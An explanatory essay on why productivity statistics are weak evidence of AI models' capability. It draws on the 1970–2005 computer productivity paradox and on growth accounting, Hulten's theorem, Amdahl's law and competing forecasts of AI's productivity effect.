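# What the productivity paradox teaches about inferring AI capability from deployment data

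## What is being inferred, and from what

Economists use the term "productivity paradox" when a new technology spreads without the rise in productivity that people expected from it. The best-known statement of the paradox comes from Robert Solow's 1987 book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up about a decade later, and most economists now credit computers for it. In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's line to AI in a note: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (reported in Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*).

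People have used the lack of a visible AI effect in the data as evidence about what models can do, what kind of work they automate and how many people use them. Slok inferred from three years of ChatGPT with no trace in the data that AI would probably help workers in some sectors rather than replace them in all. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, also expects weak growth, but "not because the technology is weak". He blames a bottleneck that AI creates and earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Stephen Messer (2026), the founder of an AI company, treats the speed at which benefits reach the economy as a measure of adoption in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*.

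Solow was complaining about this kind of looseness in his review of a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, which announced a revolution in manufacturing through programmable automation. They said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because the new technologies' effect on it would depend on "how effectively they are used". Solow called this a cop-out. Cohen and Zysman had a point, since a powerful tool can sit idle or be used for the wrong job. But if a writer can always blame poor use, no statistic could count against the claim. Anyone judging AI from its economic results has to separate what the technology can do from how well it is used, and still say what evidence would count against their conclusion.

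### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, after adjusting for inflation. It can rise for reasons that have little to do with better technology, for instance because each worker has more machinery. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth left over after they account for growth in labour and capital. The method is growth accounting, which Solow himself helped to introduce in 1957. In the version that Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, uses, growth in labour productivity has three parts:

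Δln(Y/H) = α(ΔlnK − ΔlnH) + (1 − α)ΔlnLQ + ΔlnTFP

Y is output, H is hours worked, K is capital and LQ is labour quality, roughly the education and experience of the workforce. α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and Δln is approximately a growth rate. The first term on the right, capital deepening, is the contribution of extra capital per hour worked.

Suppose output grows 3% in a year, hours 1%, capital 4% and labour quality 0.3%, with α equal to one third. Labour productivity then grows 2%. Capital deepening contributes a third of the 3-point gap between capital and hours growth, which is 1 point. Labour quality contributes two thirds of 0.3, or 0.2 points. That leaves 0.8 points for TFP.

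Now suppose a boom in data centres raises capital growth to 5.5%. If the new capital is put to productive use, output grows 3.5%, labour productivity grows 2.5%, and TFP growth stays at 0.8%. If the chips sit idle and output still grows 3%, labour productivity growth stays at 2% and TFP growth drops to 0.3%. The AI models could be equally capable in both cases. TFP is a residual, so it includes the effects of idle equipment, good management and statistical error as well as technical progress.

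Something like the first case may be under way. Sytsma compared the United States in 2010–2019 with the period from 2023 to mid-2025. Capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, labour quality from 0.2 to 0.4, and TFP growth only modestly. The comparison is descriptive and does not show that AI caused any of these changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Federal Reserve researchers found labour productivity similarly growing faster than TFP. They took this as a sign that individuals were working faster but the workforce as a whole had not necessarily become more efficient. But more capital per hour would produce the same split, whatever individuals were doing with AI.

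### Three explanations for one weak result

An insurer might give its claims staff an AI model and find, a year later, that they settle no more claims per hour than before. Perhaps the model cannot do the work because it misreads the handwritten forms. Perhaps it can, but it makes mistakes often and unpredictably enough that staff check every claim and lose the time they gained. Or the model may do the work well, but few staff use it, or claims still wait two weeks for a doctor's letter, so faster reading makes no difference.

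Capability is what a model can do when someone gives it suitable tools, instructions and effort, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Reliability is how consistently the model does what it is capable of, across repeated tries and ordinary variations of a task. Use covers who works with the model, how much, and whether the surrounding work allows its output to make a difference.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to distinguish capability from reliability. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and ran each question six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. With several tries at each question, they got at least one answer right in every group. When the test required 16 correct answers per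 group, four for each question, their average fell to 86%.

That drop is smaller than it would be if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions, and a question that a model nearly always gets wrong looks more like a small gap in capability than like inconsistency. The group scores cannot separate the two, because a model gets full credit for capability if it can answer any one of the four. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy work in general.

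For agents, meaning models that take actions such as browsing the web or issuing refunds, the evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and also reworded the instructions and injected faults. Accuracy improved substantially over that period, while reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on general assistant tasks. How far reliability lags behind accuracy is uncertain, because the study used only two benchmarks and one agent set-up for each. The lag still matters for interpreting economic data. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Whether a given model pays off for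 a firm can therefore depend on how much the firm has to spend on checking its work.

The evidence for weak use is rougher. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared what AI agents could do with how much people used AI in nine occupations, and found capability ahead of use. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, makes a stronger claim in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026). He says that even if models stopped improving, people would still be using only a small part of what current ones can do. He estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most have not applied it on any scale, and some are less productive for now because they hired people to work out what to do with it.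 These are one informed observer's estimates, but if they are right, average productivity gains would be weak even though the models are strong.

### From capability to outcome

Seven links connect what a model can do to a figure in the national accounts: capability, reliability, adoption, depth of use, complementary investment, competition and prices, and measurement. Lee (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes the tasks AI can perform from those it performs in practice, and notes that the gap depends on costs, data, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance.

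Adoption is easy to confuse with depth of use. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率* ("Why have hundreds of billions of dollars for AI failed to raise productivity?"; Gao, 2026), published by Yicai, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% of the executives reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives averaged an hour and a half of use a week. Their staff may use it far more, but the 70% clearly includes a lot of light use.

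Usage records can show growth that a yes-or-no adoption survey misses. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that companies buy for their staff. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of tokens (word fragments) the chatbot produced for these customers grew about sevenfold. Among firms that already had the product at the start, it grew nearly fourfold, yet an adoption survey would have recorded "yes" for those firms on both dates. Longer answers also add tokens, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot did four times as much work.

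Complementary investment covers the processes, skills, data and organisation that a user must change or build before benefiting from a technology. The insurer, for example, might have to receive doctors' letters electronically before reading claims faster helps anyone. In medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. Coding assistants, by contrast, spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release.

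A real saving may not appear where people look for it. If every insurer saves the same amount and cuts premiums to match, customers gain and profits stay flat. Similarly, Slok argued that fierce competition among AI sellers has pushed prices for users toward zero, so the sellers' revenue can understate the value users get. National accounts also largely omit the benefit of free services, which, as Sytsma notes, include chatbots.

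The share of labour hours a firm saves with AI is the share of staff who use it, times the share of their hours in which they use it, times the share of time it saves in those hours. Suppose half the staff in one firm use AI for a tenth of their hours, and it cuts those hours by 40%. In another firm, everyone uses it for 40% of their hours, and it cuts those hours by 5%. Both firms save 2% of their hours, though the AI is eight times as effective per hour of use in the first. A manager who knows only the 2% cannot tell how effective the AI is. With good usage records she can work out the saving per hour of use, but this measures uplift (how much faster people work with AI than without it), which still mixes the AI's capability with its reliability, the time spent checking its work and the skill of its users.

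Analysts can therefore infer capability from an outcome only when they know the other links, and at present nobody can work those out from theory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of validated models connecting technical capability to social effects as a gap in the field, and describes even the step from coding ability to developer productivity as difficult.

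One bad link is enough to produce a weak outcome, and it could be any of the seven. If AI caused a strong outcome, the capability must have been there, along with adequate reliability and use, but it is hard to establish that AI was the cause.

### Evidence that both sides expect

Probability theory gives Solow's complaint an exact form. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that models can do most of the work their developers claim, H₂ the hypothesis that they cannot, and E a piece of evidence, say three years of flat TFP growth. Then

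P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the odds on capable models after seeing E, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. When both hypotheses make E equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking E is or however well it fits a story someone already prefers.

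Slok's note has this problem. He allowed that AI might take time to show up in the macroeconomic data, but added, "Maybe not." If long delays are normal, flat data after three years are nearly as probable with strong models as with weak ones, so they provide little evidence about capability.

Anyone who dismisses a flat result because it is exactly as likely whether models are strong or weak must also dismiss a rise, since a rise would then be equally likely in both cases too. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, a rise can still be informative. Suppose a visible rise by now had a 5% chance if models are strong and a 1% chance if they are weak. A flat result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.99, which barely changes the odds, while a rise would multiply them by five. Cohen and Zysman never committed to any such numbers, so neither result could have counted against them.

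### Deployment data, from nearest to farthest

Deployment data are any records of AI in real use. The more steps there are between a record and the model, the more a reader must know before inferring capability from it.

| Kind of data | What it records | What a reader must also know |
|---|---|---|
| Task logs | Requests to a model and its responses | Why users chose those tasks; whether the output was right |
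| Worker experiments | Speed or quality of work with and without AI | Whether the workers, tasks and model resemble the ones in question |
| Adoption surveys and usage totals | Who uses AI, and how much | What they use it for, and how well it does |
| AI companies' revenue | What customers pay | Prices, competition, whether buyers got what they hoped for |
| Company accounts and executive surveys | Output, costs, profits, managers' impressions | All of the above, plus reorganisation and demand |
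| National productivity and GDP | Output of the whole economy | Every link in the chain, plus everything else that moved the economy |

Even evidence this close to capability needs careful interpretation. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations with its model Claude from November 2025 and found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Although this resembles a capability test, Claude itself assessed success from the transcripts, and users chose the tasks, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations on the Claude website and app. A task may be missing from the logs because Claude cannot do it or because nobody thought to try it. The logs also don't show what happens after a session ends, which is partly why Anthropic's June 2026 edition added a survey asking users how AI was changing their work.

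Lee observes that companies keep much of their usage data to themselves and log it inconsistently, while government surveys have falling response rates and are published long after the data are collected.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the US evidence, completing most of the analysis by June. They found small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and judged that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably had causes older than generative AI. They also found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so we should expect small aggregate effects however capable the models are.

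## A test on a known case: computers, 1970 to 2005

The capabilities of older computers are not in dispute, unlike those of today's AI models. A machine built in 1987 has the same speed and memory now as then, and its programs still give the same results. Computers also repeat a calculation without variation, so the reliability problem mostly does not arise here. By 1987 computers kept bank ledgers, ran payrolls and booked airline seats, and an office worker with a desktop machine could recalculate a budget in seconds. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reports that the computing power delivered to the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (Attewell, 1994) states that 25 years of microelectronics had revolutionised many products and services and the way goods are made. If productivity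 figures are a good guide to what a technology can do, they should have followed this growth in capability at least roughly.

### The productivity record

US productivity growth halved after 1973, recovered after 1995 and slowed again after about 2004. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) gives figures up to the late 1990s. The last column of the table covers the computers, software and communications equipment that businesses own.

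| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) | Contribution of information technology capital to output growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 2.95 | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| 1973–90 | 1.44 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1990–95 | 1.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1995–98 | 2.37 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Jorgenson and Stiroh count the services of housing and household durables as output, so their rates differ a little from the official ones. McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001) puts labour productivity growth at 2.5% a year for 1995–2000, against 1.4% for 1972–95. A follow-up by the McKinsey Global Institute found productivity still growing at 2.6% after the dot-com bubble burst, though many observers had expected the gains to vanish. Growth slowed again around 2004, to roughly its pace before 1995.

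Computers improved throughout this period. The slowdown after 1973 is especially hard to reconcile with inferring capability from productivity, because annual labour productivity growth fell by 1.5 percentage points while information technology's contribution to it doubled. Something else must have pulled growth down, and economists never settled what it was. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributes most of the slowdown to a "mysterious" deceleration in total factor productivity (TFP).

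### Brynjolfsson's four explanations

By the early 1990s, researchers had spent years looking for productivity gains from computers and had found little. Brynjolfsson sorted the possible reasons into four groups: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

The mismeasurement explanation is that computers improved the quality, variety and speed of service, which output statistics mostly miss. For example, cash machines lead people to write fewer cheques, which can lower a bank's measured productivity. The lag explanation is that firms and workers need time to learn to use computers, so the costs come before the benefits. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effects on a firm's organisation were strongest after two to three years.

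Redistribution means a firm uses computers to take business from its rivals, perhaps through better market research, and the industry as a whole gains nothing. Under mismanagement, firms buy computers they don't need or add them to old procedures without changing the procedures, and faster processing only creates a backlog for the next person.

Mismeasurement or lags would mean that the benefits were real but unmeasured or delayed, whereas redistribution or mismanagement would mean that the economy had gained little. Brynjolfsson suspected that measurement problems accounted for most of the gap. He also noted that redistribution could not explain weak results inside firms, because it implied that firms spending heavily on computers should have outperformed their competitors.

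Several early studies found weak results from computers inside firms. Gary Loveman examined 60 manufacturing business units and estimated that information technology had added almost nothing to their output over five years. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt calculated that each extra dollar spent on it in US manufacturing returned about 80 cents. William Cron and Marion Sobol found that medical supply wholesalers that used computers heavily tended to perform either very well or very badly. Brynjolfsson warned that some of the data were unreliable, and later studies with larger samples of firms found that computers added to output. So even evidence closer to the technology than national productivity statistics could mislead.

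The economist Stephen Roach compared types of worker instead. Output per production worker rose 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell 6.6%, even though information workers had most of the computers. Brynjolfsson pointed out that such ratios can mislead. If scheduling software lets a firm replace two lorry drivers with one clerk, the firm becomes more productive, but its output per clerk falls.

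None of Brynjolfsson's four explanations is that computers were incapable. Researchers could see that the machines worked, so they looked for the problem in the later steps between a working computer and measured productivity. Applying the same list to AI unchanged assumes that the models are capable and reliable.

Brynjolfsson also estimated how large an effect to expect. The stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output. A 20% return on that stock would raise output by 2%, but the stock took some 30 years to build up, so the gain was only about 0.06 points of growth a year. If the true return had been anywhere from −20% to +40%, growth would still have changed by no more than about 0.1 points a year, which is too little for national statistics to show whether the investment was terrible or excellent.

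The same calculation works for a single office worker with about $10,000 of equipment. At a 20% return, the equipment would yield $2,000 a year, while the worker cost the employer around $100,000 a year in salary and overheads.

### A small share of the capital stock

Oliner and Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, reached much the same view through growth accounting. Their *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994) examined the complaint that companies were not getting their money's worth from computers. They concluded, as they later put it, that there was "no puzzle", only unrealistic expectations.

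From 1991 to 1995 the stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year, but hardware's share of national income was only 1.4%. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to output growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Nobody observes the income share directly, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it:

income share = (r + δ − π) × value of computers / value of output

Here r is the real return that all capital earns, δ is the rate at which computers depreciate, and π is the change in their price relative to other prices, which is negative for computers. For personal computers in 1997, r was about 4%, δ was 30% and π was −34%, so a machine had to earn 68% of its value in a year to be worth owning. At roughly that return, hardware that earns 1.4% of total income is worth only about 2% of a year's output.

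This formula assumes that firms buy the right amount of each kind of capital, so that computers earn the same net return as other capital. The result therefore estimates what computers would have added if firms had bought them sensibly, and it is not evidence against mismanagement.

Other assumptions lead to very different estimates. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, allowed for the disruption that new computers cause and estimated that they had *reduced* growth by 0.27 points a year in 1985–98. Karl Whelan assumed that most old machines stay fully productive until their owners scrap them, and estimated a gain of 0.82 points for 1996–98, compared with Oliner and Sichel's 0.58 and Jorgenson and Stiroh's 0.36. Oliner and Sichel objected that Kiley's model implies a sharp fall in the cost of support and training once the investment boom ends, whereas mature computer systems still need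 plenty of both.

By 2000 Oliner and Sichel had used the same method and found a larger contribution from computers. Between 1996 and 1999 the hardware stock grew 36% a year and its income share rose to 1.8%, so its contribution reached 0.62 points. With software and communications equipment, the total was 1.08 points, twice the figure for the early 1990s. Falling prices drove much of the buying. According to Jorgenson and Stiroh, computer prices dropped 15% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 28% a year from 1995 to 1998.

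Labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 points of this to the increase in information technology available per hour of work, and 0.26 to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them, together about two-thirds of the acceleration. Total factor productivity growth in businesses outside the computer and chip industries added 0.32 points, which their method cannot explain.

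Unlike Cohen and Zysman, Oliner and Sichel had used a method that later data could have contradicted. It implied a small effect while the stock of computers was small and a larger one once it had grown, and productivity did rise when it grew. This supports the method only modestly, because the calculated contribution goes up whenever firms buy more computers, useful or not, and a single rise in national productivity could have had other causes.

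### Where the acceleration came from

Computers can raise productivity in the factories that make them and in the offices that use them, but only the gains in offices reveal much about what a computer can do for its owner. Jorgenson and Stiroh distinguished the two. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises when a manufacturer gets more computing power from the same labour and materials. If a bank buys that computing power, the resulting rise in its output per hour counts as capital deepening, and only gains beyond the normal return on the purchase count as TFP growth.

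Jorgenson and Stiroh traced the recovery in total factor productivity growth largely to the industries that produced information technology. Finance, insurance and real estate, along with other services, had invested heavily in the technology, but their productivity growth still lagged. Jorgenson and Stiroh said that poor measurement of services might partly explain this, but they found little sign that wider benefits had spread from the makers of computers to the users.

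Productivity growth was 1.35 percentage points faster in 1995–99 than in 1972–95. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, Gordon (2000) classed 0.54 points of that acceleration as cyclical, because productivity usually grows faster than its trend in a boom, and the other 0.81 as trend. He found no acceleration in trend TFP growth in the 88% of the private economy outside durable manufacturing, the sector that makes computers, telecommunications equipment and other long-lived goods.

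Gordon's explanation was diminishing returns. Computer power kept getting cheaper, but people's time and attention did not grow to match it. A word processor that runs ten times faster barely helps someone who still types at the same speed. He concluded that the greatest benefits of computers probably lay a decade or more in the past.

Oliner and Sichel replied that it is hard to separate trend from cycle in the middle of an expansion. New data had also weakened an earlier version of Gordon's case. In mid-1999 he had put the trend acceleration at 0.3 points, all of it from making computers. After the government revised the national accounts that October, his estimate rose to 0.5 points, 0.2 of which came from the rest of the economy. Productivity also kept growing fast after the boom, until about 2004, whereas a temporary gain should have disappeared when the boom ended. Finance, which had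 looked like a poor user of computers, was among the industries behind the continued gains.

The McKinsey Global Institute studied individual industries, with Solow chairing its advisory committee. Six sectors explained nearly all of the acceleration in productivity growth: retail, wholesale, securities, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In the other 70% of the economy, small gains and losses cancelled out. These other sectors accounted for 62% of the increase in the intensity of information technology use, yet their TFP growth fell from 0.4% a year in 1987–95 to −0.3% in 1995–99.

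Walmart was the main cause of the productivity gain in general merchandise retailing. In 1987 it had 9% of the market and was 40% more productive than its competitors. By the mid-1990s it had 27% of the market and was 48% more productive, and its competitors had to copy it to survive. They raised their productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. Some of what they copied depended on computers, such as wireless barcode scanning and the electronic exchange of orders with suppliers, but very large stores and bulk purchasing did not. Nearly half of the measured gain came from richer customers choosing more expensive goods rather than from better operations.

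Drug wholesalers provide the clearest evidence about capability. They automated their warehouses with barcodes, scanners, picking machines and stock-control software under price pressure from large retailers. The researchers note that most of this technology dated from before 1995, so it had been able to do the work for some time before competition pushed the wholesalers to use it.

McKinsey and Oliner and Sichel measured different things, so McKinsey's conclusion that information technology was "only one of several factors" does not contradict Oliner and Sichel's two-thirds. Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, which credits a scanner with the normal return on its price, whatever led the firm to buy it. The McKinsey researchers asked what led firms to change, and often found that it was a competitor or a new regulation. It is also unsurprising that so few sectors produced the acceleration.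 Some industries speed up and others slow down in any period, so a handful can account for the whole net change. In 1998–2003, seven sectors produced 85% of US productivity growth.

*Return of the Solow Paradox* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared 387 manufacturing industries over 1980–2009 by the share of their investment that went into computers. An industry one standard deviation above the average on this measure gained roughly an extra 10% in output per worker each decade. But nearly all of this gain came from industries that made computers. Among the other 359, the advantage peaked at a few per cent in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009.

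The researchers then tried another measure, the use of 17 advanced technologies such as computer-controlled machine tools and robots. The gains were larger, but they too levelled off after 1999. Under both measures, output in the technology-heavy industries fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose because employment fell faster. If computers were cutting costs, those industries should have been expanding.

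The study covers only manufacturing, and its comparisons between industries would miss any benefit that all of them shared. Industries can also lose output to imports for reasons unrelated to computers. Still, if the recovery of the 1990s had been when computers began to transform every industry that used them, the gains in these factories should have continued after 1999, as computers became far more powerful.

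### What observers would have concluded in 1987 and 1999

Someone in 1987 whose only evidence about computers was the productivity figures would probably have concluded that computers could do little of value, because productivity growth had halved as they spread. That conclusion would have been wrong about what computers could do, but nearly right about their contribution to growth, which was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year at the time.

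A likelihood ratio shows how weak the evidence was. Suppose capable computers should have added 0.25 points to annual growth and useless ones nothing, and that other influences on growth follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If growth comes out exactly where useless computers would leave it, the likelihood ratio for capable computers is exp(−0.25² / (2 × 0.5²)), or 0.88. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance that computers are capable at 47%. If the expected effect had been a full point, the ratio would have been 0.14 and the chance would have fallen to 12%. The 0.5 is an invented figure and probably too low, which would overstate the strength of the evidence, since growth had just dropped by 1.5 points for reasons nobody could explain.

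By 1999 productivity was growing almost as fast as before 1973. A second observer with only those figures would have concluded that computers had finally become useful throughout the economy. Computers were capable, but this observer would have dated the capability to about 1995, although the drug wholesalers' equipment already existed by then. The observer would also have expected benefits in the 70% of the economy where McKinsey found almost none. Part of the rise came only from chip makers getting better at making chips.

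It would also have been wrong to credit the acceleration in productivity growth to the Internet, the most conspicuous technology of 1999. Oliner and Sichel estimated that electronic commerce had saved a total of about 0.2% of one year's output, spread over several years. McKinsey estimated that Internet retailing contributed less than 0.01 percentage points to the acceleration.

Computers kept improving after 2004, but someone who kept reasoning this way would have had to conclude a few years later that they were becoming less capable. The slowdown may fit Gordon's view that the *benefits* of computers had reached diminishing returns.

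The observer in 1999 judged the capability of computers more accurately than the observer in 1987, which we would expect if a visible rise in productivity is stronger evidence than a flat record. Both would have learned more by spending an afternoon using a computer and looking around a warehouse than they did from the productivity data.

### How far one case can support a rule

The productivity recovery of the 1990s is now a standard argument for patience with AI. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, quotes researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco who think that, if the present resembles the mid-1990s, an AI boom may have begun that will become clear only in retrospect. The history of computers cannot show whether that resemblance holds.

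Computers are a counterexample to the claim that capable technologies always raise national productivity within twenty years, since they had not done so by the late 1980s. But one case can't show how often a technology with no measured effect on productivity goes on to produce a large one. Estimating that would require many such technologies, including those that never raised productivity, and few economists write about those.

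Electric motors are the usual second example, because factories also took decades to benefit from them. The two cases are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem, because economists tend to write about technologies that succeeded. Let p be the share of technologies that later pay off, among those with heavy funding and flat early records. If economists had picked two such technologies at random, the chance that both succeeded would be p², so two successes would favour p = 0.9 over p = 0.3 by 0.81 to 0.09, or nine to one. If economists only wrote about successes, two successes would be certain whatever p is, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Actual selection is less extreme, so the two cases still favour the higher value, but by much less than nine to one.

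The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor around 1990, before productivity recovered. This counts in the analogy's favour, because he was making a forecast that could have been wrong. But the analogy gives no clear deadline, so someone who can choose the starting date can defend almost any technology for a long time. The wait until 1995 was over forty years if it began with the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, and fourteen if it began with IBM's personal computer in 1981.

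Failed technologies would also teach different lessons about capability. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years but never became a commercial success, so its weak returns did not mean the technology didn't work. Machine translation in the 1960s had weak returns because it translated badly. Survivorship bias therefore does more damage to the prediction that AI will pay off later than to the warning that weak returns need not mean weak models, which Concorde supports as well as computers do.

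McKinsey studied three "paradox" sectors alongside its six successes, and these three are the closest thing to a sample of failures in the computer literature. Hotels, retail banks and long-distance data carriers had all invested heavily in information technology while their productivity growth slowed. The banks had bought an average of two personal computers per employee in four years, and both banks and hotels had collected large amounts of customer data that they had not yet used productively. But the researchers chose these sectors because the investment had disappointed, so the three cases out of nine can't be used to estimate how often such investment fails.

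## How large an effect should be visible by now

Flat productivity is evidence against the capability of AI models only if capable models would have produced a visible rise by now. Brynjolfsson's estimate showed that even an excellent return on computers could be undetectable in the national figures. A similar estimate for AI depends on what share of the economy's work the models affect and how much they save on that work.

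### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up many small improvements. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's weight in the economy. Applied to tasks that AI makes cheaper:

ΔlnTFP ≈ Σ sᵢcᵢ

Here sᵢ is task i's share of all costs, and cᵢ is the fraction by which AI lowers that task's cost. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the gain is 0.6%, meaning the economy can produce the same output with 0.6% fewer resources. The formula leaves out new products and faster research, and it is accurate only for small changes.

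### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who also worked on the study of computers in manufacturing described earlier, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by multiplying four numbers.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | Ratings from 2023 of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of what computer vision systems cost |
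| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | The average of two experiments, which found 14% for customer support and 40% for writing |
| Labour's share of costs | A little over half | Industry data |

The first two factors give 4.6% of the economy, and the last two give a cost saving of about 14.4%. Their product is 0.66%, which is the total TFP gain over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered this estimate slightly, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and AI should save less on hard ones. His estimate had changed little by June 2026, when *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave it as roughly 0.55%.

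Every factor except labour's share is based on tools from before 2025. The customer-support staff used an assistant built on GPT-3, and the writers used the ChatGPT of early 2023. The 23% figure comes from image-recognition systems that a firm would have to build for each task, whereas it can use one chatbot for hundreds of tasks.

In November 2025 Anthropic applied the same framework to newer data. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without help. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated the time saved at about 80%. If the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and 1.1 to annual TFP growth.

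The 80% is probably too high. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. The randomised trials that Anthropic lists also found smaller savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. Anthropic later cut its estimate by about half to allow for failed tasks, as The Decoder reported. Among requests made through its API, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours.

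Anthropic's original TFP figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's. Most of the gap comes from the time saved per task, although *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two, attributes all of it to that. Anthropic measures savings in logarithms. On that scale, a fivefold speed-up counts as 1.6 and Acemoglu's 27% as 0.3, a ratio of about five. The remaining factor of three comes mainly from the amount of work affected. Dividing Anthropic's ten-year gain of 18% by 1.6 implies that AI affects about 11% of work, against Acemoglu's 4.6%.

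*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) estimates how time savings grow as models improve. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks from their professions, each using one of 13 models or no model. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The gains were much larger for analysis and writing than for multi-step tasks that used other software, but participants had only a chat window with few tools, which put the models at a disadvantage on the multi-step tasks.

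From these results and Acemoglu's framework, Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Larger savings per task cannot explain the gap between this and Acemoglu's estimate. If AI affects only 4.6% of the economy, as Acemoglu assumes, the formula gives a gain of at most 4.6%, even if AI does all the affected work at no cost. The 20% estimate must assume that AI affects far more of the economy. Only part of the disagreement among forecasters is therefore about AI's capability, because they also disagree about how much work it will affect.

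### Bottlenecks

Anthropic's calculation holds each task's share of costs fixed. This becomes unrealistic when AI makes some tasks much faster and leaves others alone, because the slow tasks then take up most of the time. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and everything else takes as long as before, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose the insurer's claims staff spend 40% of their time reading and drafting, and AI makes that part five times faster. The total speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or 1.47, so they settle 47% more claims an hour. If a better model made reading and drafting 50 times faster, the total speed-up would rise only to 1.64, and a model that did them instantly would raise it to 1.67.

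Inferring a model's capability from the total speed-up is therefore unreliable. A manager who measured a total speed-up of 1.60 would infer that AI reads and drafts 16 times faster than her staff, but if she measured 1.65, she would infer 66 times faster. Few firms know their output per hour accurately enough to distinguish the two.

The same formula lowers Anthropic's original estimate of the rise in output per hour over the decade from 18% to about 10%, if AI speeds up 11% of work fivefold and the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since people can often do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 18%.

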